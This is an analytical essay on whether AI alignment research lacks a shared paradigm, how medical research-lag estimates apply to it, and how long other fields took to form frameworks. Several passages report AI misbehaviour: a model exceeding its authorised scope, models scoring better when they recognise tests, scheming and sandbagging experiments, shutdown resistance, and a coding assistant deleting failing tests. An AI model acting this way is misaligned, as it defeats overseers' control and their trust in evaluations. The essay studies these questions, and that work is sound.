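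Navaie also checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person assessed all ten, and with so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, so alignment researchers seem willing to admit doubt in print, but they appear much less used to having someone else check their results.

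Shared tests would help, but they wouldn't amount to a paradigm. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) described all of AI as lacking a paradigm, and gave planning research as an example. Planning researchers had agreed on benchmark problems, such as delivering packages with the least time and fuel, but still made little progress. According to the book, they tended to choose a favourite method first and then ask the questions it could answer.

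### Safety cases and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

While these disputes remain open, AI companies still have to decide whether to release models, so they need working standards. One is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals now use it too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

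A simple safety case might claim that an AI assistant can't help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The argument could be that every such attack requires certain skills and that the assistant lacks one of them, and the evidence would be test results showing that it lacks that skill. Without the argument, a reader can't tell why those tests matter. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in one published template for AI safety cases, which supported the claim that the system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack with evidence but no argument.

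Their larger complaint is that alignment researchers mostly write safety cases for models that developers have already built, arguing that testing found no serious problem. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. They judge an aircraft engine safe based on the choices they made throughout its development, not only on test results. Alignment researchers have borrowed the format of a mature standard, but they don't yet agree on what makes a safety case convincing.

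Working standards can stop a product's release even without a shared framework. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI didn't need a theory of human values to make that decision. The model exceeded its limits, and people who disagree about nearly everything else in alignment could agree that this was a failure.

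If the model had passed, the result would have been much harder to interpret. Suppose a model completes *n* independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, a failure rate of 0.3% is still plausible. For a model that people use ten million times a day, that would mean 30,000 daily failures.

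This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A model that recognises a test may therefore score better than it deserves. Navaie adds that if a model can hide its behaviour, an apparent pass may itself be a sign of deception.

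Passing a test shows that, under the test conditions, one version of a model didn't do the things the testers were looking for. This may be enough for a narrow tool in a controlled setting. To conclude that a general-purpose model will stay within its limits after release, researchers also need an accepted account of how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour elsewhere. Kuhn describes the same requirement for instruments. Someone who builds a device to measure wavelengths of light has to use optical theory to show that its numbers are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may decide that it has measured nothing. Alignment researchers have many tests, but no such theory that all of them accept.

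### Agreement in four subfields

The amount of agreement varies so much between specialties that an overall rating would hide most of the variation. The ratings below are judgements based on Kuhn's criteria.

| Subfield | Agreed problems? | Agreed methods? | Agreed criteria of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes for pleasing the people who judge the answers; disputed as a measure of alignment |
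| Interpretability | Partly | Partly | No |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Several candidates | Only where somebody can check the answer |
| Agent foundations | Broadly | Only the rules of mathematical proof | No |

**Training from human feedback** is the part of alignment closest to having a paradigm. In the standard version, people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher on those predictions. The early successes attracted many researchers and left them well-defined problems to work on. Some have removed the second model and trained directly on the comparisons, while others have replaced part of the human judgement with written principles. Another group measured what happens when training optimizes the predicted score too strongly. Großmann reports that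 performance on a more trustworthy measure first improved and then got worse.

Smart and colleagues describe reliance on preferences as the dominant technical paradigm in AI alignment. They object to its assumptions, including the idea that preferences adequately represent what people value. If they are right, the subfield has a bad paradigm rather than none.

**Interpretability** has a disputed framework. Even the name of its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, has no single meaning. It usually refers to attempts to give a causal account of a model's internal workings, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that "mechanistic" had several meanings, including one broad enough to cover all interpretability research. They trace the confusion to a split between the newer mechanistic community and researchers who were already studying how language models work.

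In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm. Sharkey identifies two waves of research within it, the second of which has entered a crisis, and suggests that a third may be about to begin. For Kuhn, a crisis happens when an established approach keeps running into results it can't explain, so a field must have an approach before it can have a crisis. One reader answered that people who say "preparadigmatic" mean that there is no satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter most. Both can be right, because researchers share techniques and assumptions but many doubt that these will lead to what alignment needs.

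Researchers also disagree about their goals. Some want to understand the model, while others want to change its behaviour or detect a fault better than a simpler method. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the two aims don't coexist for long, because work that has to beat simpler methods on a measurable task will survive whether or not it produces understanding. The same result could therefore be a success by one standard and a failure by the other.

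**Scalable oversight** addresses the clear problem of how to supervise a model that knows more or can do more than its supervisor. In one proposed method, debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A supervisor who can't judge the answer directly may still be able to judge who won the argument. Researchers can test debate by withholding information from the supervisor and comparing the verdict with the known answer. They can't make that comparison in the cases debate is meant for, where nobody knows the answer. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, improvements in models also make it harder to tell whether supervision has removed unwanted behaviour, which makes it difficult to compare proposed methods.

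**Agent foundations** fits the label best. Its researchers broadly agree on a cluster of questions, according to Dovetail's definition, and mathematicians can check their proofs. They don't agree on which definitions to start from, or on when a theorem about an idealised agent applies to a real AI system. Work on logical induction, for instance, set out a standard for reasoning under uncertainty about mathematical facts, then gave an algorithm that meets it. Anyone with the training can verify this result, but that doesn't settle how much it helps in building a well-behaved AI.

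### Where the label fits

"Preparadigmatic" therefore describes agent foundations well, but not training from human feedback. It applies to alignment as a whole in the sense that no single achievement guides research in every camp. This mixture would not have surprised Kuhn, who wrote in the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that his division between the periods before and after a paradigm was much too schematic, because each competing school already works from something much like a paradigm. The label is misleading when people take it to mean that no part of the field can make progress until all of it agrees.

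Alignment may never need a single paradigm. Like medicine, it exists to meet a need outside the field, and a heart surgeon and a psychiatrist can both help patients without sharing a theory or a set of instruments. But each has some way of telling whether the patient got better. Alignment researchers can judge results when a current system breaks a clear rule or gives an answer that people can check, but they have no agreed way to do so for a system whose work people can't judge. For such systems, the label fits all four subfields, even training from human feedback, because the people comparing answers could no longer tell which was better.

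## Can a lag estimate be carried over to a field without a shared framework?

A medical research lag is the total time people take to recognise a result as worth pursuing, develop it into a treatment, test it, get it approved and persuade doctors to use it. Each wait has its own causes, so a total of 17 or 24 years fits alignment only if alignment has similar waits for similar reasons. Otherwise, the estimate may include waits that alignment doesn't have, or omit waits that alignment has but medicine mostly avoids.

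### The parts of a medical lag

*How long does biomedical research take?* splits its lags finely enough to make the comparison. The table groups the stages of three of its case studies, gives their lengths in years, and adds the nearest counterpart in alignment. Some figures are estimates because the team couldn't date every event exactly.

| Stage | Amlodipine (blood pressure) | Olanzapine (psychosis) | Screening for swollen abdominal arteries | Nearest counterpart in alignment |
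|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to first study in people | 3 | 4 | 0 | Getting an idea to work on a real model |
| First study in people to start of large trials | 3 | 7 | 6 | Experiments on current models |
| Start of large trials to first research review | 10 | 5 | 14 | None for the trials; disputes over what a result shows |
| First review to first policy statement | 7 | 4 | 5 | None required |
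| Policy statement to national roll-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | Releasing an updated model |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 | |

Development has a clear counterpart in alignment, since engineers have to turn an idea into something that runs on a large model. But the counterpart may not take a similar amount of time. Even among drugs, one study the team reviewed found that the average time from patent to launch ranged from 8.5 years for drugs against infections to 15 years for drugs that act on the immune system.

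The comparison starts to fail at the testing stage. In all three cases, more than half of the lag fell between the first study in people and the first research review. Much of that time was unavoidable. Some of the swollen arteries that screening finds would never have burst, so some screened men have dangerous surgery they don't need. Only a large trial could show whether screening prevented more deaths than it caused. The researchers suggest calling the whole period "time elapsed" and keeping "time lag" for avoidable delays.

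Alignment has no close counterpart to a clinical trial. Its researchers do have better control groups than doctors, because they can run a modified model on thousands of tasks overnight and compare it with an otherwise identical copy. But the patients in a trial resemble the people who will later take the drug, while researchers worried about far more capable AI have no such systems to test, and watching a current model for ten years would do little to make up for that.

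We therefore shouldn't subtract the 12 years between olanzapine's first study in people and the first review from its total of 20 and treat the remaining 8 as an alignment lag. The trials persuaded doctors who might have disagreed about the drug, and alignment researchers need another way to persuade colleagues who disagree.

Alignment also has no close counterpart to drug licensing. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new drug, but no regulator licenses individual alignment techniques, and an AI company can use a new technique in its next model as soon as its managers agree. Companies have release checks, like the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but these apply to a whole model rather than to each technique used in it.

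Even in medicine, approval time depends heavily on the rules. HIV drugs had the shortest final-stage trials and the shortest development times because the American regulator let companies apply for approval of almost all of them without completing large trials. In Britain, the body that now issues national treatment guidelines didn't exist until 1999, and some older evidence took longer to lead to a recommendation partly because nobody was responsible for making one.

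Adoption was quick for the two drugs, but cognitive behavioural therapy took ten years to go from the first policy statement on its use for depression to national roll-out, partly because there were too few trained therapists. An alignment technique that changes how a company trains its model is more like a drug in this respect, because every user gets it with the next release. A technique that needs thousands of skilled people to check the model's work would be more like therapy. A company might also delay either kind for a long time if it made the product slower or less capable.

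### Settling what a result shows

Medical specialists use research reviews to decide what a set of trials shows. Alignment researchers must answer the same kind of question, usually without an agreed form of trial, and reaching an answer that way can take a long time and end badly. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare experiments on AI scheming (the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users don't want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

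A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". By 1978, researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the whole field.

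A research lag measured from the chimpanzee Washoe's first signs would have no endpoint, because years of encouraging results never led to a practical use. The researchers had not said in advance what would count as language, or how they would distinguish it from signing to get food.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has a similar gap, because it has a definition of scheming but no clear theory of what would count as evidence of it. In many experiments, researchers give a model one goal and then show it information that points towards another. If the model pursues the second goal, it may be scheming, or it may just be following what it takes to be an instruction. The team suggests an innocent version of the same set-up, where nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two options. Researchers would tell it to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another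 is better.

Another experiment tested sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. Researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models gave more wrong answers, which obedience would also explain. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to state their hypotheses and add control conditions so that the next experiment can distinguish between the explanations. They don't conclude that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems. They wrote in 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face gave researchers a real incident to study alongside the staged ones.

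Some of these disputes move quickly. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, reported that models sometimes resisted being shut down mid-task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a brief investigation of the same test environment. The team read the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was trying to finish what it saw as its main task. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the resistance disappeared.

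One of Palisade's researchers replied that the group had never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive and also thought the models were mostly trying to finish the task. The two groups still disagreed on a narrower point, because Palisade had tried a similar instruction and still seen some resistance. Despite their different starting points, they agreed on much of the explanation and could investigate the rest by changing a prompt and running the test again. Researchers who disagree about how a much more capable system would behave can't run such a test.

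### The case for a longer delay

Lag estimates borrowed from mature sciences start counting after a field has agreed on many of its basic concepts and measurements. The chemists who first made amlodipine didn't have to settle what blood pressure was or how to measure it. An alignment researcher who builds a deception detector may first have to convince colleagues that what it detects is deception. If so, a lag estimate from medicine leaves out the time it takes to reach that agreement.

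*What do paradigm shifts look like?* raises the possibility that researchers will need a paradigm shift before they can make substantial progress towards aligning superhuman AI. If so, funders today might mostly back long shots. Otherwise, they can choose some metrics and pay people to improve them.

Researchers may also discard much of what they produce before then. One participant in a forum debate guessed, without offering data, that more than 80% of alignment's output would eventually be discarded, and thought 80% might be optimistic for a field at this stage. Discarding work would lower the chance that a given result is ever useful, but it would not lengthen the lag for the results that survive.

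In another forum exchange, one participant questioned whether alignment has to wait for anything so dramatic, arguing that most progress in many fields comes from small improvements that combine easily. For example, one team can find better training data for a language model while another improves the training algorithm, and the finished model benefits from both. Another participant replied that only small improvements remain in such fields because somebody has already solved the hard central problem. The first participant answered that many deep-learning researchers hadn't noticed when this happened in their field, so alignment researchers might not notice either.

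They disagreed largely about which systems the methods had to work on. The defender of small improvements thought that careful use of current approaches might bring the risk of handing control to a superintelligence down to perhaps 25%. The other participant couldn't think of a current technique that would plausibly still work on an AI so far beyond people. The argument for a longer delay is much stronger for such systems than for next year's coding assistant. It depends on researchers needing some agreement they don't yet have, not on the exact share of work they discard.

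### Fast software

An AI company can replace a model for its users almost overnight, while a drug company can't do the same with pills people already have at home. Researchers can try a new training method on a small model within days. If it works, the company can use it in the next release, and if it causes trouble, the company can often go back to the old version. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a few decisions can reach most users.

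Those companies also hurry to fix faults that annoy customers. Commercial pressure seems to have helped in medicine too. Once olanzapine's maker knew its final trials had succeeded, it carried out a worldwide plan to get the drug approved quickly. According to *How long does biomedical research take?*, the non-drug interventions probably had fewer such pressures.

Some alignment work appears to be reaching products before the field has a shared framework. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with written specifications for their behaviour. The essay presents this as its author's intuition, so it is weak evidence for any particular rate of improvement. It also argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes, and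 that problems such as adversarial robustness (making models withstand deliberate attempts to get them to misbehave) are not fully solved.

Quick adoption doesn't guarantee a quick benefit. For 25 years, doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a precaution, without evidence that it worked. Anyone who measured the lag only up to widespread use would have counted lidocaine as a research success. An AI company could likewise adopt an alignment technique within months, but it might take years to learn whether the technique had made the model safer or only made it look safer.

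Faster testing helps less with this than one might expect. Navaie points out that a general-purpose system can receive an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance. Faster testing covers more of those inputs, but never all of them. Test results may also go out of date. Olanzapine is the same molecule it was in its first trial, while an AI company may replace its model within a year, and evidence that a technique worked on the old model may not apply to the new one.

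Software can make the lag to first use very short, which is a good reason to reject a 17-year estimate for a fix that developers can try and check on today's models. But when a technique's benefit depends on how future systems behave, that speed mostly shortens the time to first use, which was already the easiest part of the wait.

### No agreed start or finish

A more radical objection is that an alignment lag has no definite length yet, because researchers can't agree on which result marks its start or which event marks its end. Suppose that in 2026 researchers publish a paper describing a method for detecting deception in AI, and in 2028 they demonstrate it on a large model. One company starts using it in 2030, an outside team replicates the demonstration in 2031, and every leading developer has adopted it by 2036. The lag is ten years from the first paper to adoption by every leading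 developer, two years from the demonstration to first use, and minus one year from the replication to first use.

Somebody who cares about safety would probably prefer the end point to be the day when the method catches a dangerous deception that people would otherwise have missed. Researchers could date that event only if they agreed that the model was being deceptive, and Summerfield and colleagues say they don't yet know how to settle that kind of question.

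Medicine has a milder form of this problem, and Hanney's team still produced useful figures by applying one definition to every case as consistently as it could. Alignment researchers could do the same for narrow events, such as by measuring the time from the first paper on a technique to its first use in a commercial model. They wouldn't need to agree on what alignment is. That lag would be well defined, but it wouldn't show how long the technique took to make anyone safer.

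Researchers might also agree on how to record evidence before they agree on what it proves. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, with a scoring system for checking whether a paper follows them. In a small trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was high, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The code is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge a claim, and it deliberately doesn't certify that any system is safe. Navaie notes that standards of evidence in medicine have also made claims about treatments more reliable without removing all doubt.

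The objection therefore holds for a question like "How long until alignment research becomes useful?" but not for one that asks about the time between two observable events. A planner who wants a number has to name those events, then argue separately that the chosen end point is relevant to safety.

A lag estimate taken from medicine is probably too long for faults that people can see and check in current products, because most of that lag came from trials and official decisions that alignment doesn't have. It is probably too short for methods that must work on systems whose output people can't judge, because researchers would first have to agree on what evidence would show that such a method works.

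### A two-stage example

A small model can show how much the missing stage might matter. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for alignment. Suppose that useful work has to wait for a shared framework, that the framework has a 5% chance of forming each year, and that a fixed translation lag follows. If *q* is the yearly chance and *L* is the translation lag in years, the chance of reaching practical use within *t* years is:

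1 − (1 − *q*)^(*t* − *L*)

This applies when *t* is greater than *L*. Before that, the chance is zero because even if a framework formed immediately, there would be too little time for translation.

If a shared framework has a 5% chance of forming each year, the median time until it forms is about 13.5 years (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). Adding Mansfield's 7-year lag for industry gives a median total of about 20.5 years. To finish within 10 years, the framework would have to form in the first 3, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With medicine's 17-year lag, the median total is about 30.5 years and the chance of finishing within 10 is zero.

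A planner who used only the 7-year lag would expect the work to be ready three years before a ten-year deadline. Under the two-stage model, the work misses that deadline about six times out of seven.

Changing the yearly chance changes the answer enormously:

| Yearly chance that a framework forms | Median formation time | Median total with a 7-year lag | Median total with a 17-year lag | Chance of use within 10 years with a 7-year lag |
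|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 76 years | 86 years | 3% |
| 2% | 34 years | 41 years | 51 years | 6% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 20.5 years | 30.5 years | 14% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 13.6 years | 23.6 years | 27% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 10.1 years | 20.1 years | 49% |

Using medicine's 17-year lag instead of industry's 7-year lag adds ten years to the median in every row. Lowering the yearly chance that a framework appears from 10% to 2% adds nearly 28 years. The choice of lag may therefore be the smaller uncertainty, at least for work that needs a framework first.

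The yearly chance of a framework emerging is hard to narrow down from alignment itself, since the field has only one history and, by assumption, no framework has emerged yet. One crude approach is to treat every possible yearly chance as equally plausible at the outset, then update on the years that have passed without a framework. After *N* such years, this gives an even chance that the framework will take at least another *N* + 1 years.

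Two people who agree on the history of alignment research can get different estimates if they disagree about when the field began. Counting from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 gives 10 years without a framework, which implies a 21% chance of one within the next 3 years and an even chance within 11. Counting from about 2001, when a few people were already writing about how to make AI "friendly", gives 25 years without one. The three-year chance then falls to 10%, and it takes 26 years to reach an even chance.

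The model assumes that the yearly chance of finding a framework is constant, so the expected wait never gets shorter, however much researchers learn. In practice, the chance should rise over time if they are making steady progress, and could fall if they are stuck on a mistaken idea. The model also assumes that the framework eventually leads to something useful. If researchers discard 80% of today's results, as the forum participant guessed, the chance that a particular result is in use within 10 years drops from 14% to about 3%.

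This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it keeps the two stages separate. Medical researchers often start one stage before the previous one has finished. For example, the first randomised trial of screening for swollen arteries began in 1989, two years before an earlier community study reported its findings. If alignment engineers could do four of the seven years of translation while the framework was still forming, the median would fall from 20.5 years to 16.5, and the chance of finishing within 10 years would rise to 30%. But they would have to prepare for the right framework or have tools that would be useful under any of the likely ones.

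### When the first stage can be skipped

Some alignment work doesn't need a shared framework, such as fixing a coding assistant that deletes failing tests. Developers can observe the fault in a current system, and people from every camp in alignment would call it a fault. After changing the training, developers can count how often the assistant still does it, and they can release the improved version without settling what human values are. The formation time for this problem is effectively zero. The translation lag may also be well under 7 years, since the fix doesn't have to wait for patient trials or national policy.

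A method's need for a shared framework depends mostly on whether researchers agree on what would count as success and can observe whether they have achieved it in the setting where they plan to use the result. Training from human feedback meets both conditions only while people can tell which answer is better. A method can therefore skip the first stage for today's models but still have to wait for a framework before anyone should rely on it for much more capable ones.

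Whether an agenda can skip this stage may matter more than how long the stage lasts. With the earlier 5% yearly chance and 7-year lag, an agenda that certainly needs a framework has a 14% chance of being useful within 10 years, assuming it works. Doubling the yearly chance to 10% raises that to 27%. If the yearly chance stays at 5% but there is a 40% chance that the agenda doesn't need a framework, its ten-year chance is 40% plus 14% of the remaining 60%, or about 49%.

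It therefore makes sense for a funder comparing research agendas to ask what each could deliver while researchers still disagree about the foundations. An interpretability team might promise to find a known kind of fault in a current model more reliably than ordinary testing does, and the funder could check that within a year or two. If the same team promised to prove that a future superintelligence had no hidden goals, the funder would need to know what the field would accept as proof, and its lag estimate would have to include the time needed to find that out.

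## How long did other young fields take, and did useful results wait?

Alignment has only one history, so estimates of how long its first shared framework will take have to draw on other fields. Five that historians know well are electricity, continental drift, steam engines, smallpox vaccination and modern cryptography. Each case needs dates for when the research began, when most researchers came to share a framework, and when somebody put the research to practical use. Historians could dispute most of these dates, and choosing a different one often changes the estimate by decades.

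### Electricity

Around 1706 Francis Hauksbee, who performed experiments for the Royal Society in London, built a machine that charged a spinning glass globe by friction. This is a reasonable start date for the field because experimenters could now produce electric effects on demand, and because Hauksbee comes first in the list of the period's important experimenters in Kuhn's *The Route to Normal Science*. Kuhn writes that there were almost as many views of electricity as experimenters on the list.

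Some early electrical researchers treated attraction as the basic effect and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound. Others thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. Stephen Gray discovered conduction in 1729, and neither view could explain more than its simplest cases. People who thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors could explain conduction, but they could not explain many of the attractions and repulsions.

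Benjamin Franklin published *Experiments and Observations on Electricity* in 1751, 45 years after Hauksbee's machine. That is the end date here because Franklin's theory could account for nearly all these effects about equally well. Kuhn says only that electricians could first take the foundations of their field for granted sometime between 1740 and 1780.

Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electric fluids instead of one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. But they soon decided that no experiment could tell the two versions apart, so both sides carried on with the same research. Apparently the members of a field can share a framework while still disagreeing about something as basic as how many kinds of electricity exist.

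The most obvious practical use was the lightning rod, which Franklin and others began putting on buildings in 1752. He had hoped a pointed rod would quietly drain the charge from a cloud, but rods protect buildings mostly by carrying the strike to the ground. His theory quickly led to a useful device, even though he was partly wrong about how it worked.

### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in a talk in January 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because he could not convincingly explain what could push a continent through the ocean floor. He also greatly overestimated how fast Greenland was moving, which weakened his case.

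The evidence that changed geologists' minds came mostly from the sea floor, which nobody could survey in detail until after the Second World War. In 1962 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes on either side of the ridges as a record of that spreading. By 1968 several researchers had described the Earth's surface as a small number of rigid moving plates, and earthquake records fitted the description. Counting to 1968, the lag from Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal of continental drift was 56 years.

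Geology was an established field that took 56 years to replace its framework, so this case is a poor guide to how long a new field needs to find its first one. Kuhn dates the first paradigm in historical geology to the early nineteenth century, following James Hutton's work. The geologists who rejected Wegener already agreed on how to read layers of rock, and they used that knowledge to find coal and oil.

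Plate tectonics had practical uses of its own. It implied that one plate was sliding under another off the coast of Oregon and Washington, although the area had no written record of a great earthquake. In 1987 Brian Atwater reported buried marshes along the Washington coast that had dropped suddenly below the tide, as land does in such earthquakes. Oregon adopted stricter earthquake standards for new buildings in the 1990s. If we count 1987 as the date of use, the lag from plate tectonics was 19 years.

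California passed its Field Act in 1933 without waiting for any of this, a month after an earthquake wrecked many public schools in Long Beach. The act required public schools to withstand earthquakes. Engineers could see which buildings had fallen down without knowing why the ground had moved.

### Steam engines

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but 1712 is the usual start date for steam power because Thomas Newcomen built the first commercially successful steam engine with a piston that year. A spray of cold water condensed steam in the cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Mine owners used the engines to pump out water and had 104 running by 1733. James Watt's improved design later in the century roughly doubled their fuel efficiency.

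Newcomen built his steam engine before thermodynamics existed, but other people had already studied the air pressure that drove its piston. Historians disagree about how much of that research he knew, so the engine may have drawn on some existing theory.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 how much work any engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates. He reached this result while believing that heat was a fluid that passed through the engine without being used up, much as water passes over a mill wheel. Rudolf Clausius corrected the mistake in 1850 by combining Carnot's reasoning with the newer finding that engines turn some of their heat into work. In its modern form, the limit is:

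maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin) can turn at most 1 − 303/373, or about 19%, of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines managed 1% or less. An engineer could use the formula to work out how much of the loss was avoidable and to see that hotter steam would raise the limit.

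Newcomen to Clausius is 138 years, or 112 if the count stops at Carnot. Kuhn would stop much earlier, since he credits the first paradigm in the study of heat to Joseph Black, whose main discoveries date from around 1760. That would cut the time the field took to form to about 50 years, and Carnot's mistaken view of heat as a fluid would belong to the field's first framework rather than to the confusion before it.

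### Smallpox vaccination

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, took matter from a cowpox sore on a milkmaid's hand and scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Six weeks later he deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Jenner published his findings in 1798, and by about 1800 doctors in several countries were vaccinating patients.

When Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, nobody knew why it worked. This report dates the explanation to 1876, 80 years later, when Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax and gave other researchers a model for linking one germ to one disease. Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation and silkworm disease would support a date in the 1860s, while some doctors still rejected germ theory in the 1880s. Even Koch could not have seen the cause of smallpox, a virus too small for his microscope.

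Doctors' limited understanding of vaccination caused both harm and delay. Jenner thought smallpox vaccination protected people for life, but outbreaks among vaccinated adults later showed that the protection fades. Doctors also passed the vaccine directly from one person's arm to another's, which sometimes spread syphilis. For most of the 19th century, they didn't know how to make a vaccine for any other disease. The next vaccine for people came 89 years after Jenner's, when Pasteur introduced his rabies vaccine in 1885. By then Pasteur was weakening germs in the laboratory, so he no longer needed to find a naturally mild relative of each disease.

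### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed giving each person a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message, and a private key for decrypting it. They hoped that the theories of information and computation would change "this ancient art into a science". They had only suggestions for how to build such a system, but in April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented a working one, RSA.

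Researchers still had no precise definition of what it meant for the system to be secure. RSA used a trapdoor function, a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without extra information. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that this might not be enough. A function could be hard to reverse for a random number but easy for an English sentence, and an eavesdropper who couldn't recover the whole message might still recover part of it.

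Their definition starts with any yes-or-no question about a message that is easy to answer once you have read it. Suppose that somebody who hasn't seen the encrypted message can guess the answer correctly with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. The system is secure to within a small margin ε if nobody with realistic computing power can use the encrypted message to guess correctly with a probability above:

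*p* + ε

Plain RSA fails this test, although nobody knew how to break it. RSA always encrypts the same word in the same way, so if a client sends a stockbroker either "buy" or "sell", an eavesdropper can encrypt both words with the broker's public key and see which one matches. Goldwasser and Micali solved this by making encryption random, so that every message has many possible encrypted forms. They proved that their scheme met the definition, provided that a number theory problem Gauss discussed in 1801 is hard.

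This field took six years to form, from 1976 to 1982, the shortest time of the five. UMBC's *2012 Turing Award Winners* credits Goldwasser and Micali with turning cryptography from an art into a science, and the Weizmann Institute describes their 1982 paper in the same terms. Both pages announce a prize, and Goldwasser works at Weizmann, so they are likely to be favorable. But 1982 also fits Kuhn's criteria, because researchers could then agree on what a solution had to achieve and compete to find better ones.

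Practical use took longer. Van Oorschot writes in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* that public key cryptography had little noticeable effect on society in its first decade. The US National Security Agency began using it in secure telephones in the second half of the 1980s. The office program Lotus Notes brought it to businesses in 1989, 12 years after RSA and 7 years after Goldwasser and Micali's paper. Most people first relied on it after March 1995, when the Netscape browser began using it to protect web traffic such as credit card payments.

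Missing theory explains little of this delay. Early computers were too slow for the calculations, and banks wanted years of evidence before they would trust a new algorithm. The wait also varied by application. WhatsApp switched on encryption for at least a billion users in April 2016, 40 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. It could do this because one company ran the whole system. Email users would need many separate organisations to agree on whose keys to trust, and in 2020 van Oorschot saw no prospect of secure email that works between all of them.

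### The range of formation times

| Field | Research begins | First shared framework | Formation time | Practical use | Use compared with framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1706, Hauksbee's machine | 1751, Franklin's book | 45 years | 1752, lightning rods | 1 year after |
| Continental drift | 1912, Wegener's talk | 1968, plate tectonics (a replacement framework) | 56 years | 1987, evidence of great earthquakes in Washington | 19 years after |
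| Steam engines | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1850, Clausius's thermodynamics | 138 years | 1712, pumping mines | 138 years before |
| Smallpox vaccination | 1796, Jenner's experiment | 1876, Koch's work on anthrax | 80 years | About 1800, vaccination in several countries | About 76 years before |
| Public-key cryptography | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 1982, Goldwasser and Micali | 6 years | 1989, Lotus Notes | 7 years after |

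The longest formation time in the table is 23 times the shortest. In the two-stage model, median waits of 6 and 138 years would correspond to yearly chances of about 11% and 0.5%. This range is wider than the one that already gave very different answers.

Much of the variation comes from the start dates. Each field has a later date and an earlier one that a historian could defend:

| Field | Later start | Start used above | Earlier start |
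|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 22 years (1729, Gray discovers conduction) | 45 years | 151 years (1600, William Gilbert's experiments with amber) |
| Continental drift | 6 years (1962, Hess on sea-floor spreading) | 56 years | 372 years (1596, Abraham Ortelius suggests that the Americas were torn away from Europe and Africa) |
| Steam engines | 26 years (1824, Carnot) | 138 years | 152 years (1698, Savery's pump) |
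| Smallpox vaccination | 19 years (1857, Pasteur on fermentation) | 80 years | 155 years (1721, English doctors begin inoculating with smallpox itself) |
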